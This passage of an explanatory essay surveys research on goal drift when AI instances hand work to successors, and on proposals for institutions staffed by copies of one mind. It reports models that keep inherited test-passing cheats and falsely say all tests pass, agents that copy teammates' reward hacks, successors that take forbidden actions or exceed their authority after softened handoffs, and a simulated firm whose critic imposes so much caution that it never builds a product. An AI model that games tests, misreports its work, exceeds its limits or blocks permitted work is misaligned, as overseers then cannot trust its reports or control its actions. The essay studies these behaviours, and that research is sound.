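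| Model | Taking over GPT-4o-mini's fund | Own fund, after the goal was reversed | Taking over an emergency room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Kept to the goal | Switched | Recovered |
| GPT-5-mini | Kept to the goal | Switched | Recovered |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually saw the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Recovered |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually saw the goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Recovered |
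| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Switched | Recovered |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Did not switch | Some drift remained |

A model that keeps its goal when it works alone may therefore lose it when it inherits another agent's work. The size of the effect is uncertain because all the successors inherited the same run. The researchers could not explain the exceptions by how well models follow instructions in general. In a separate test, Qwen was among the better models at following its main instructions when a user contradicted them, yet it readily drifted from its goal after taking over the run.

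In the second test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the experimenters rewrote its instructions to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that does not reason before acting kept buying profitable polluters. The reasoning version noticed the conflict and wrote, "OH NO! I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" But its earlier choices had followed the instructions it had at the time. An instance that finds a mismatch between its instructions and the record can't tell from these alone whether its predecessors strayed or the operator changed the goal. It should follow the current instructions in either case, but a dated note about the change would keep it from treating good work as a mistake.

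The third test put the agent in charge of an emergency room queue, with instructions to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patients' deaths and threats of bad publicity put pressure on the agent. The drift score here is the share of possible ordering mistakes the agent makes, so an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front scores worse. A low score shows obedience, which may not be the same as good conduct.

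Successors recovered much better here than in the trading test. Menon and colleagues think this is mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, but they also mention the length of the history and the models' own values. Values seem the least likely explanation, since they would presumably favor treating the sickest first. But *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that values do matter for coding agents, which readily abandon instructions that conflict with values such as privacy and security but resist drifting away from those values. A relay may therefore be more likely to preserve the library's wish to delete reading histories than an equally clear instruction to save them for advertisers.

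### New decisions and inherited ones

The trading models often pursued the right goal with new money but left existing investments unchanged. In a longer version of the test, GPT-4o-mini first had to reduce emissions for 32 quarters as a temporary measure and then maximize profit. Ten quarters later, other models took over. Most correctly identified profit as the current goal and bought profitable stocks with each new budget, but they did not sell the green stocks they had inherited, despite instructions to use the entire portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the fund fully back to its goal. In a run without a takeover, Qwen was just as reluctant to sell green stocks it had bought itself. It described two of them as a drag on returns, then added that it had no explicit orders to sell them.

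Much newer models have a similar weakness. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to repair the work, tell the team what had happened and make no false claims about the work. Five leading models of late 2026 passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of the takeovers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%. Part of the gap may arise because finding and repairing a fault takes more work than avoiding it.

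Most of the failures were in coding. The five models failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code, though in many cases the model had seen it. In one task, the earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the faulty test fail. In a similar task where the earlier model had edited the test itself, GPT-6 Astra kept the edit and Opus 5.5 undid it.

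Showing the successor a list of its predecessor's changes helped more when the predecessor had cheated by editing a test than when it had added a special case to the program. Edited tests survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, while special cases survived in 16 of 24, down from 22. A special case is harder to recognize as tampering than an edited test because it looks like ordinary code that someone may have had a reason to write.

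An instance can have the right goal and still preserve what an earlier instance built for the wrong one. Suppose the library's fourth instance hides returned loans instead of deleting them. The fifth has the library's original request and follows it in its own features, so the new overdue notices leave no record. It doesn't change the returns feature, because that feature works and nobody has asked for a change. The program then does only part of what the library asked, and an inspection of the fifth instance's work alone would find nothing wrong.

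Menon and colleagues found one remedy for this that clearly worked for only one model. They had added a sentence to the fund's instructions saying that the goal covered existing investments as well as new money. GPT-5-mini consistently corrected the inherited portfolio with that sentence but had trouble doing so without it. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. An operator could similarly tell each instance that the library's request applies to code its predecessors have already finished.

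### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Agents can also imitate others working at the same time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

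Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The record still showed them a method that passed the test. When the record also showed that auditors had later overturned a cheat's approval, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if the cheat was not already marked as accepted in the record. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, compared with 82% for a cheat marked as accepted.

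Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' work. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so exposure does not always make cheating spread. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but it often left a predecessor's cheat in place. This suggests that refusing to write a cheat and removing an inherited one are different abilities.

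These experiments concern teammates more than successors, but two bear on relays. In one, agents copied a cheat in 84 of 84 cases when the record attributed it to a teammate, and in 72 of 84 when it attributed the same code to their own earlier attempt. So agents in that setting did not especially favor their own past work, as one might have guessed from the reversed trading goal.

The other tested whether cheating carries over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be chance. The handoff removed most of the bad example's influence. However, the new agent had a new problem, while in Wu's coding tasks the successor continued the same problem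 and the bad example was in the code.

Even a correct precedent can lead a model to break a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small model that correctly sent two email addresses cleared for release, then also sent a restricted one. When the two earlier questions were about room numbers instead, the model refused to send the restricted address. The earlier email answers gave it a pattern that fitted the forbidden case as well as the permitted ones.

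### Rules that notes drop or soften

Keeping the full record, as Liu recommended, can make the goal harder to preserve because the record contains every bad example along with the facts. But notes don't reliably preserve a goal either.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions in which the software had summarized the conversation to save room. The summaries kept about 81% of the 269 constraints users had given. They dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from the product itself, but a rule about conduct may leave no trace there. For example, if the library says "never test with real borrowers' records" and the notes omit this, an agent can't learn the rule by reading the code.

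A rule can also stay in the notes but no longer read as binding. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one model reviewed a task for obstacles, such as a missing security approval for sending a document, a second wrote the handoff, and a third acted on it. The reviewer always found the obstacle. No successor took the forbidden action when the handoff carried over the reviewer's finding directly, but 61% did when it left the approval for someone to sort out later, and 24% did when it mentioned a similar case or an exception from the past. Many handoffs still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality or a point to check.

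The experimenters had told the successors not to stop for caveats alone, so these percentages probably exaggerate the danger. The effects of repairing the handoff are more informative. In one comparison, 81% of successors took the forbidden action without a repair. Adding only the missing condition, such as the approval, lowered this to 73%, while adding only an explicit statement that the action was blocked lowered it to zero. Explaining a rule helps an instance judge when the rule has expired, but the explanation may not stop it from acting unless the rule is stated too.

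Restating the original limits also works in other tests. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), five models never exceeded the limits on their authority when a shortened history included those limits, but did so 87% of the time when it omitted them. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that earlier safety rules stopped governing resumed tasks in up to 11.5% of cases with GPT-5.5. Restoring the rules and having software check each action before it ran eliminated the failure in that test.

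But restating the goal cannot be enough, since Menon's successors had the goal at the top of their instructions and some drifted anyway. The difference may be what else the successors read. In the tests where restating worked perfectly, the record showed no violations of the rule. In the trading test, the successor read the rule and then a record of 30 quarters in which a fund manager ignored it. An experiment could test this explanation by giving successors the same restated goal with a history of keeping to it, a history of drifting from it or no history. Another group could receive notes on the drifted run, to show how much of the bad example's effect survives a summary.

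### A simulated firm and its book of lessons

A chain of AI instances can keep the wording of its goal and still change how it pursues it. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a company over nine periods of technology from 1990 to 2040. Its mandate throughout was to become the most important company each period could produce, even if that meant abandoning its current business. In each period, model instances playing three departments wrote proposals, a critic called the Red Team criticized them, and a board decided what the company would be. A judge then revealed what had happened in the real world, or an imagined outcome if the period was in the future. The judge also scored the decision and added lessons to a file called the Playbook. Later proposals had to cite a lesson or argue against one.

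| Run | How the members continued | What the lessons were mostly about | Changes of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 45 fresh instances that shared only files | Technology and market structure | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | One continuous context | Market structure and buyers | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | One continuous context | Buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | Separate lasting contexts for the departments and the critic | How to test ideas | 3 of 8 |

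The first run is the closest to a relay, since each proposal, board meeting and judgment used a newly started instance of Claude Opus 5.5. The Playbook grew to about forty lessons, such as "bridges expire when the standards war ends", and the judge revised some when history contradicted them. The company reinvented itself at every opportunity, as the mandate encouraged.

In the fourth run, the critic attached numerical conditions to every proposal, such as stopping unless at least 3 of 10 support managers confirmed a problem, and every board adopted them. The lessons in this Playbook all concerned procedure, such as measuring a baseline and finding a paying customer, and none described a technology or a market. The company spent fifty simulated years on small manual trials and never built a product. It also got the highest average score for the historical periods, because the scoring rewarded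 caution. Checking ideas was meant to help the company choose its next business, but it replaced having one, much as the naturalization bureau's residence rule had displaced its purpose.

Ghosh concludes that the content of memory set each firm's character. The runs are compatible with this but can't establish it. The fourth run had both the strictest critic and the procedural Playbook, so either could have frozen the company, or the critic could have shaped the lessons. The other three runs are not independent evidence, because the later ones could probably read the first run's files, and the second reused some of its company names. In every run, the same model played both the company and the judge, and it already knew which technologies had won. Scores rose over the historical periods, but so did the signs of hindsight. The human operator wrote one of the first company's decisions because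 of a service failure.

One result suggests that a firm's existing assets constrained it regardless of its lessons. In all 24 historical periods, the judge rated the company's forecasts above its choice of what to build. In 1990, the first company's researchers predicted linked documents and an index across networks, but its board chose an email gateway that suited its existing assets. The judge assigned both ratings with hindsight, so the size of the gap means little, but the pattern resembles the behavior of the trading models that recognized the goal but kept the old stocks.

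A better experiment would use an invented history that no model could remember, give otherwise identical companies different kinds of Playbook, and vary the critic separately. Ghosh proposes the invented history, as well as test runs without a critic or a Playbook. Swapping the Playbooks would test more directly whether stored lessons can redirect a relay whose stated goal never changes.

### Instructions that change from one generation to the next

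*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) is an early study of norms that pass between generations of AI agents. Twelve agents played a game in which one could give resources to another, who received twice the amount. The richer half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to become more generous and richer, those based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Two of the five Claude groups failed to develop cooperation, the same two whose first generation had given least.

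Newcomers in the best Claude group were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while newcomers in the GPT-4o group were often less generous. That generous groups reward generosity and pass it on may therefore be only part of the explanation. The norms may also have moved toward what each model would have done anyway, like the chains of human learners that returned to their prior beliefs. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out this second explanation.

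*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison. Twenty agents, each with slightly different instructions, solved arithmetic problems for pay. When an agent went bankrupt, a model rewrote a successful agent's instructions "with variation" and a new agent started with the result. The agents didn't know how the market paid, received no feedback and didn't remember earlier rounds. In a third condition, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and whose instructions the new agents inherited.

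| Condition | Correct answers in round 1 | In round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| A charge for each token written | 37% | 10% |
| Removal by chance | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the last row could be chance, or repeated rewriting may have made the instructions more elaborate, which helps with arithmetic. Without that row, someone might credit the market with the whole improvement in the first row. The fall in the second row is clearly due to selection. Each answer earned 100 units whether or not it was right, and each token cost one unit. An agent that wrote 310 tokens per problem lost 210 units a round and used up its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. Agents that hardly worked through the problem survived longer, and their instructions spread. The original instructions described a service for answering arithmetic problems, and after 25 rounds the service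 was wrong nine times out of ten, although no agent had decided to stop caring about the answers.

In that market, the text stating each agent's task changed between generations. A harness that copies the library's request word for word into every session prevents this. If each instance instead rewrote the instructions for the next, and the library kept using whichever version produced working programs with the least effort, the line about reading histories could disappear because a program that deletes nothing is easier to write and test.

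## Proposals to staff institutions with copies of one mind

A harness that copies the library's request into every session keeps the words the same, but each instance still has to interpret them. Some writers have considered keeping the interpreter the same too, by staffing an institution with copies of one mind. An early proposal, in Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), involved brain emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a person's brain closely enough to do that person's work.

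### Workers who stop before they change

Because an emulation is software, its operator could save its state at any moment and start as many copies as the hardware allowed. Shulman's suggestions amount to this procedure:

1. Save the emulation when it is rested and working at its best.
2. Find out where its loyalties lie by putting copies through staged situations and inspecting their software.
3. For each short task, start a copy from the saved state, and delete it when it finishes.
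4. If a task requires preparation, let one copy learn the material, save that copy, and use it as the starting point for the rest of the work.

No copy would be tired or bored, so Shulman thought the procedure might multiply productivity severalfold. It would also help keep the copies loyal. Experience can change people's values, and long-lived copies would diverge from one another. A copy that works briefly has little time to change, and its replacement starts with values the operator has already tested. A government could use such copies to staff "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force", perhaps with one copy to watch each resident.

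Forgetting could also make the copies acceptable to outsiders. A country might refuse to admit a rival's weapons inspectors because they could take military secrets home. If the inspectors were copies that regularly returned to an earlier saved state, they could report a violation and then forget everything else they had seen.

Most people would object to being deleted, but Shulman argued that some would not. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone with this view might think of deletion as losing the memory of one evening. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts the risk of death. But the survey asked about a single successor, which is different from dying so that a sibling copy can take the next job. An operator would need only a few willing people, since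 it could copy them without limit. Competition would favor these copies, because cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of hardware, and even a modest advantage in productivity would let them outbid everyone else.

### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that sharing values is harder than Shulman supposed. Teams and firms do it to some extent, but nations do it much less, even though they could gain a great deal from acting together. Workers in different places have to adapt to different circumstances, which may change their values. Detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

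Brief copies of a single mind would avoid that expense, but Hanson expected them to innovate much less. Suppose one copy spends a year learning accountancy and another spends it learning surgery. There may be no way to merge them into one mind with both skills. The operator could keep one version that is fairly good at everything, but it would probably do each job worse than a specialist.

Hanson also thought that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits of shared values. An emulation could agree, before its creation, to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Society would need such rules in any case, to prevent copies of one person from robbing or enslaving copies of another.

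Nations struggle to share values, but this is weaker evidence against copying than it may seem. People have to teach their values to every newcomer, as Benedict's monks did, whereas copying a trained mind would take very little effort. Keeping the copies' values the same would be harder once they learn from their work, and how much harder depends on how a mind stores its values. If they are like a small file that the rest of the mind consults, a copy could study surgery for a year without changing them, but if they are mixed in with its habits and judgments, long training could alter both.

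Hanson conceded in a note added to the post that the workers in a line of business would probably all be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and would therefore coordinate a little better. He saw no reason to expect the same across a whole civilization. The two men disagreed mainly about scale, and a relay working on one piece of software is well within the scale at which both expected copying to help.

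### A goal kept for millions of years

Shulman returned to the subject with two co-authors in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They say little about whether anyone will set up such an institution.

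They begin with the reasons why past governments did not last.

| Cause of instability | Example | Why it might stop mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Aging and death | New leaders may have different ideas | AI systems do not age, and backup copies protect them from accidents |
| New technology and ways of living | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Invention may come to an end, and a dominant power could keep control until then |
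| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or let one happen | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers |

The second row concerns the replacement of members, the subject of all the earlier human cases, and the evidence on it is mixed. Bryan Caplan considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that without aging, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power to rivals long before old age, while a few regimes are so secure that the leader's death is the main threat to them. In that case, an institution that solved only turnover would usually gain little. The answers in the other rows mostly require worldwide power, which a charity or a firm does not have.

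Keeping an exact record of the goal is the easy part. A computer can store it many times over and repair any copy that no longer matches the rest. This does not stop the AI systems that read the record from changing, because they have to keep learning about the world in order to act in it. The Benedictines had the same trouble with an unchanged Rule. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several remedies:

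- **Resets.** If a job does not require long experience, the institution frequently returns the system doing it to a state that it has tested thoroughly.
- **Consulting an original.** When a new kind of question comes up, the institution starts an untouched copy of the first system and explains the situation. It can brief several originals in different ways and have them compare their conclusions.
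- **Majority votes.** Many systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same case independently.
- **Supervision.** A system doing research may need a long time on one problem, during which it could drift. Copies that have spent much less time on the problem have to approve each of its results.

A majority vote works well when systems make unrelated errors. If each of five systems has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if the 10% comes from a flaw they all share, as is likely with copies of one model, they will misjudge the same cases and the vote will not help.

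Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a system cannot act competently if the institution keeps resetting it. Consulting an original has a related limit, because after a thousand years the original might have to study a thousand years of history to understand the question, and that study could change its values. An institution that feared this enough could forbid philosophy or halt all technological progress so that new questions never came up. They are most confident about a civilization that stays on Earth for millions of years, partly because it could survive in complete stagnation. They know of no convincing objection to total stability but admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift. They warn that frequent resets might seriously harm AI systems that have moral status.

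All four remedies preserve the values the systems start with, so they depend on the developer having already solved alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the intended goal. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved it yet but expect that it can be done with enough time. A fairly simple solution would be enough for their institution, because its systems would not have to be smarter than people or compete with less carefully built ones, and roughly correct values might be good enough. But if the starting values are wrong, each reset restores the same flaw, and an original copy would not recognize it.

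### Copying a whole firm

Human organizations have no saved state to restore or copy. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the writer Gwern Branwen argues that this is why companies do not evolve the way living things do. Evolution requires replication, variation and selection. Companies vary, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a successful company cannot reproduce. A new division may lack whatever made its parent successful, because a company consists of people, who cannot be copied. If companies could replicate, Branwen suggests, the descendants of one superb company from fifty years ago might run every industry today.

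Dwarkesh Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes how a company staffed by AGI could work. Such a company could copy its best engineers with their "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". It could also copy whole teams whose members work well together, or replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of one chief executive. The copies would send what they learned to a central mind, which would absorb it and send out better copies. Patel was only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

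He expects no conflict of interest between the firm and its workers, since they would all be extensions of one mind. But according to a footnote to the essay, the conflict between the firm's managers and its owners would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do now. Patel and Branwen also agree that a firm needs an outside check, such as profit and loss, to keep its plans realistic. This check is slow and crude. A bankruptcy shows that something was wrong, but not which of the company's decisions, possibly billions of them, were bad.

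Perfect copying would also remove variation, one of Branwen's three conditions. If a thousand firms are identical, there is nothing to select between. Patel expects new ideas to come from lucky mistakes and deliberate experiments. Shulman similarly proposed educating thousands of copies in different ways and using the best performers as the template for the next generation. Both proposals therefore depend on workers differing before they are copied.

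### Why an organization gains from people who disagree with it

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple model that shows what variety among members contributes. Reality consists of 30 questions, each with one right answer out of two. An organization has 50 members and a "code", meaning the beliefs contained in its rules, procedures and norms. On each question a member starts out right, wrong or without an opinion, with equal probability. The code starts with no opinions. The simulation then applies up to four rules in each round:

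1. *Members learn from the code.* Where the code has an opinion that a member does not share, the member adopts it with probability p₁.
2. *The code learns from members who know more.* It considers only members who are right on more questions than it is, and tends to move to their majority opinion. If k is the number of them who disagree with the code on a question minus the number who agree, the code keeps its old opinion with probability (1 − p₂)ᵏ.
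3. *Members leave.* Each member departs with probability p₃, and a recruit with random opinions takes the vacant place.
4. *Reality changes.* The right answer to each question switches with probability p₄.

In the March model, members never observe reality or learn directly from one another, so *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) describes the code as the hub of a wheel with the members at the ends of the spokes. The notes file has the same position in a relay of AI instances.

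With only the first two rules, everyone eventually agrees with the code and learning stops, even where the code is wrong. The organization ends up knowing most when its members are slow to adopt the code and the code is quick to learn from them. Slow learners keep their own opinions longer, which gives the code time to pick up the good ones.

Recruits can have the same effect. When members learn quickly, moderate turnover improves the code, although the average recruit knows less than the person who left. "The gains come from their diversity," March writes. Suppose the code is right on 21 questions and wrong on 9. A recruit arrives right on about 10, and the chance that he is right on more questions than the code is roughly one in 100,000. But if p₁ is 0.9, after one round he will have adopted most of the code and will differ from it on only about two questions, and that chance rises to about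 7%. If five recruits arrive each round, then about once every three rounds one of them will be ahead of the code after his first round, and his correction may then enter the code.

If the recruits all share one set of opinions when they arrive, those opinions will typically correct three of the code's nine errors. No recruit will ever have the right answer on the other six, however many arrive, so the code can be right on at most 24 of the 30 questions. Varied recruits do not impose this limit, because a third of them arrive with the right answer to any given question.

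An organization whose founders are also identical does much worse. In the first round the code almost certainly copies all of their opinions, right and wrong, because there are 50 founders and the code starts out blank. After that, no member or new recruit has more right answers than the code, so learning stops at about 10 right answers out of 30, or 33%, whereas the fixed but varied groups in March's simulations ended above 70%.

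Identical recruits also cannot keep up with a changing world. March ran the model with a 2% chance that the correct answer to each question would switch in each round. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first and then fell to the level of chance, because members who all agreed with the code could not correct it. Replacing 10% of the members in each round prevented this, but it would not have done so if every recruit had held the opinions already in the code. A code that was right on 80% of the questions would then be right, on average, on 61% after 25 rounds and 54% after 50.

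March's model supports Hanson's view that short-lived copies of one mind would innovate less, but it makes the loss look larger than it would be for AI instances. March's recruits start out ignorant, so disagreement is the only useful thing they bring. An AI instance starts with a great deal of knowledge, and it can run tests that may expose an error every instance of the same AI model would have made. On the other hand, March assumes that an organization can identify the members whose knowledge is better than its code. In real organizations this is often unclear, and a newcomer with a correct objection may be ignored.

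March also modeled knowledge, while Shulman was mainly concerned with loyalty. A code that no recruit can alter suits someone who wants a goal never to change, but it also preserves mistakes about facts. In principle, an institution could have varied workers investigate and identical ones decide how to act on the findings. That would work only to the extent that the institution could separate judgments about facts from judgments about what to do, which again raises the question of how separate a mind's values are from the rest of it.

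A relay is especially exposed to the problem because an instance usually reads the notes before doing anything else. If it accepts them all, it behaves like a member with a p₁ of 1, who has nothing left to contribute to the code. Suppose the notes for the library's program treat each card as belonging to one person, but families share cards. If the model tends to make the same assumption, no instance is likely to question it. An operator could ask each instance to write down its own assumptions before it opens the notes, and then compare them with the notes. This would reveal errors that an earlier instance made by chance, but the operator would need a different model or a librarian to find errors built into the model.

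### Copying a worker who has learned the job

The saved state in a present relay is the model's weights. They are enough for some of these proposals but not for others.

| Proposal | What it requires | In a present relay |
|---|---|---|
| Give every worker the same tested dispositions | The trained weights | Available |
| Replace workers before they drift | The trained weights | Available, though files can pass on a predecessor's influence |
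| Consult an original copy | The old weights and the original request | Available as long as the developer offers the model |
| Take a majority vote | Several instances with different information | Available, but shared errors remain |
| Copy a worker who has learned the job | A saved state that includes the experience | Available only for what fits in the context window |
| Merge what many copies have learned | Weights that change with experience | Missing; the copies can only pool their notes |

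The last two rows include some of the most ambitious claims, such as Shulman's trained workers and Patel's star engineers. An operator can do something similar on a small scale by saving the history of an instance that has just read the library's code and starting ten new instances from that point. This stops working when the experience no longer fits in the context window. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, also for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel writes that the working memory of Llama 3 70B, an older open model, grows by 320 kilobytes for every token it reads. That is about 35 million times as much as its weights store per token of training text. Keeping years of work in that form would be impractical.

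Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, doubts that notes can ever be enough for a whole job. He imagines students who have never played the saxophone going into a room one at a time. Each tries to play, fails, and leaves notes for the next. He argues that no notes will enable a student to play well on the first attempt, however many students have come before.

The comparison is persuasive for skills that take practice, but less persuasive for knowledge that newcomers can use as soon as they read it, as Liu's fresh agents did with the full record. Maintaining the library's program probably depends more on such knowledge than on practice. Negotiating with its suppliers might depend more on practice, as playing the saxophone does.

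Researchers are working on ways to put experience into the weights. One method trains a model to make the same predictions it would make at the end of a long session, but without having seen the session. According to Patel, the successful products that learn from use have so far had to learn the same thing from enormous numbers of people. The coding tool Cursor, for example, trains a model to predict which edits programmers will accept, using more than 400 million requests a day. One library's project would supply very little data by comparison.

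If such methods succeed, a relay would have workers that learn on the job, but its instances would lose much of their protection against drift. Patel notes that most alignment research concerns frozen weights, and that a malicious user might be able to plant a hidden flaw in a model that learns from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi warning that safety tests done before release might no longer be valid. Copies in different workplaces would also diverge. Patel welcomes this because today's leading models are so similar, and March's results suggest that an organization could benefit from it too. It would be a setback for Shulman's plan, because the operator would have to test a worker's loyalties again after each round of learning.

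### When a new model takes over the posts

A reset protects a goal only while the institution keeps using the same saved state. When an operator adopts a new model, that model fills every post in the relay at once, and the operator's test results from the old model may not apply to it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly more capable than the last and having several of the older ones check its decisions. They add that an institution could avoid the problem by never improving its AI. An operator who rents a model does not have that option once the developer withdraws it.

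While both models are available, the old one could review the new one's changes to the returns feature. If they disagreed, library staff could check which had understood the request. The new model might also improve the notes, as a varied recruit improves the organizational code in March's model, because it arrives with some different assumptions. The benefit may be modest, because Patel counts fewer than five prominent models and says they have all learned from roughly the same data.

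Changing models is easy at present because a project's experience is stored in its files. Patel points out that a programmer can start a project with one company's tool and finish it with another's. If models learned on the job, he expects switching to be like dismissing an employee with months of experience at the organization and hiring an untrained intern. The library might then keep a model it knew was careless about reading histories, because no other model had as much experience with its program.
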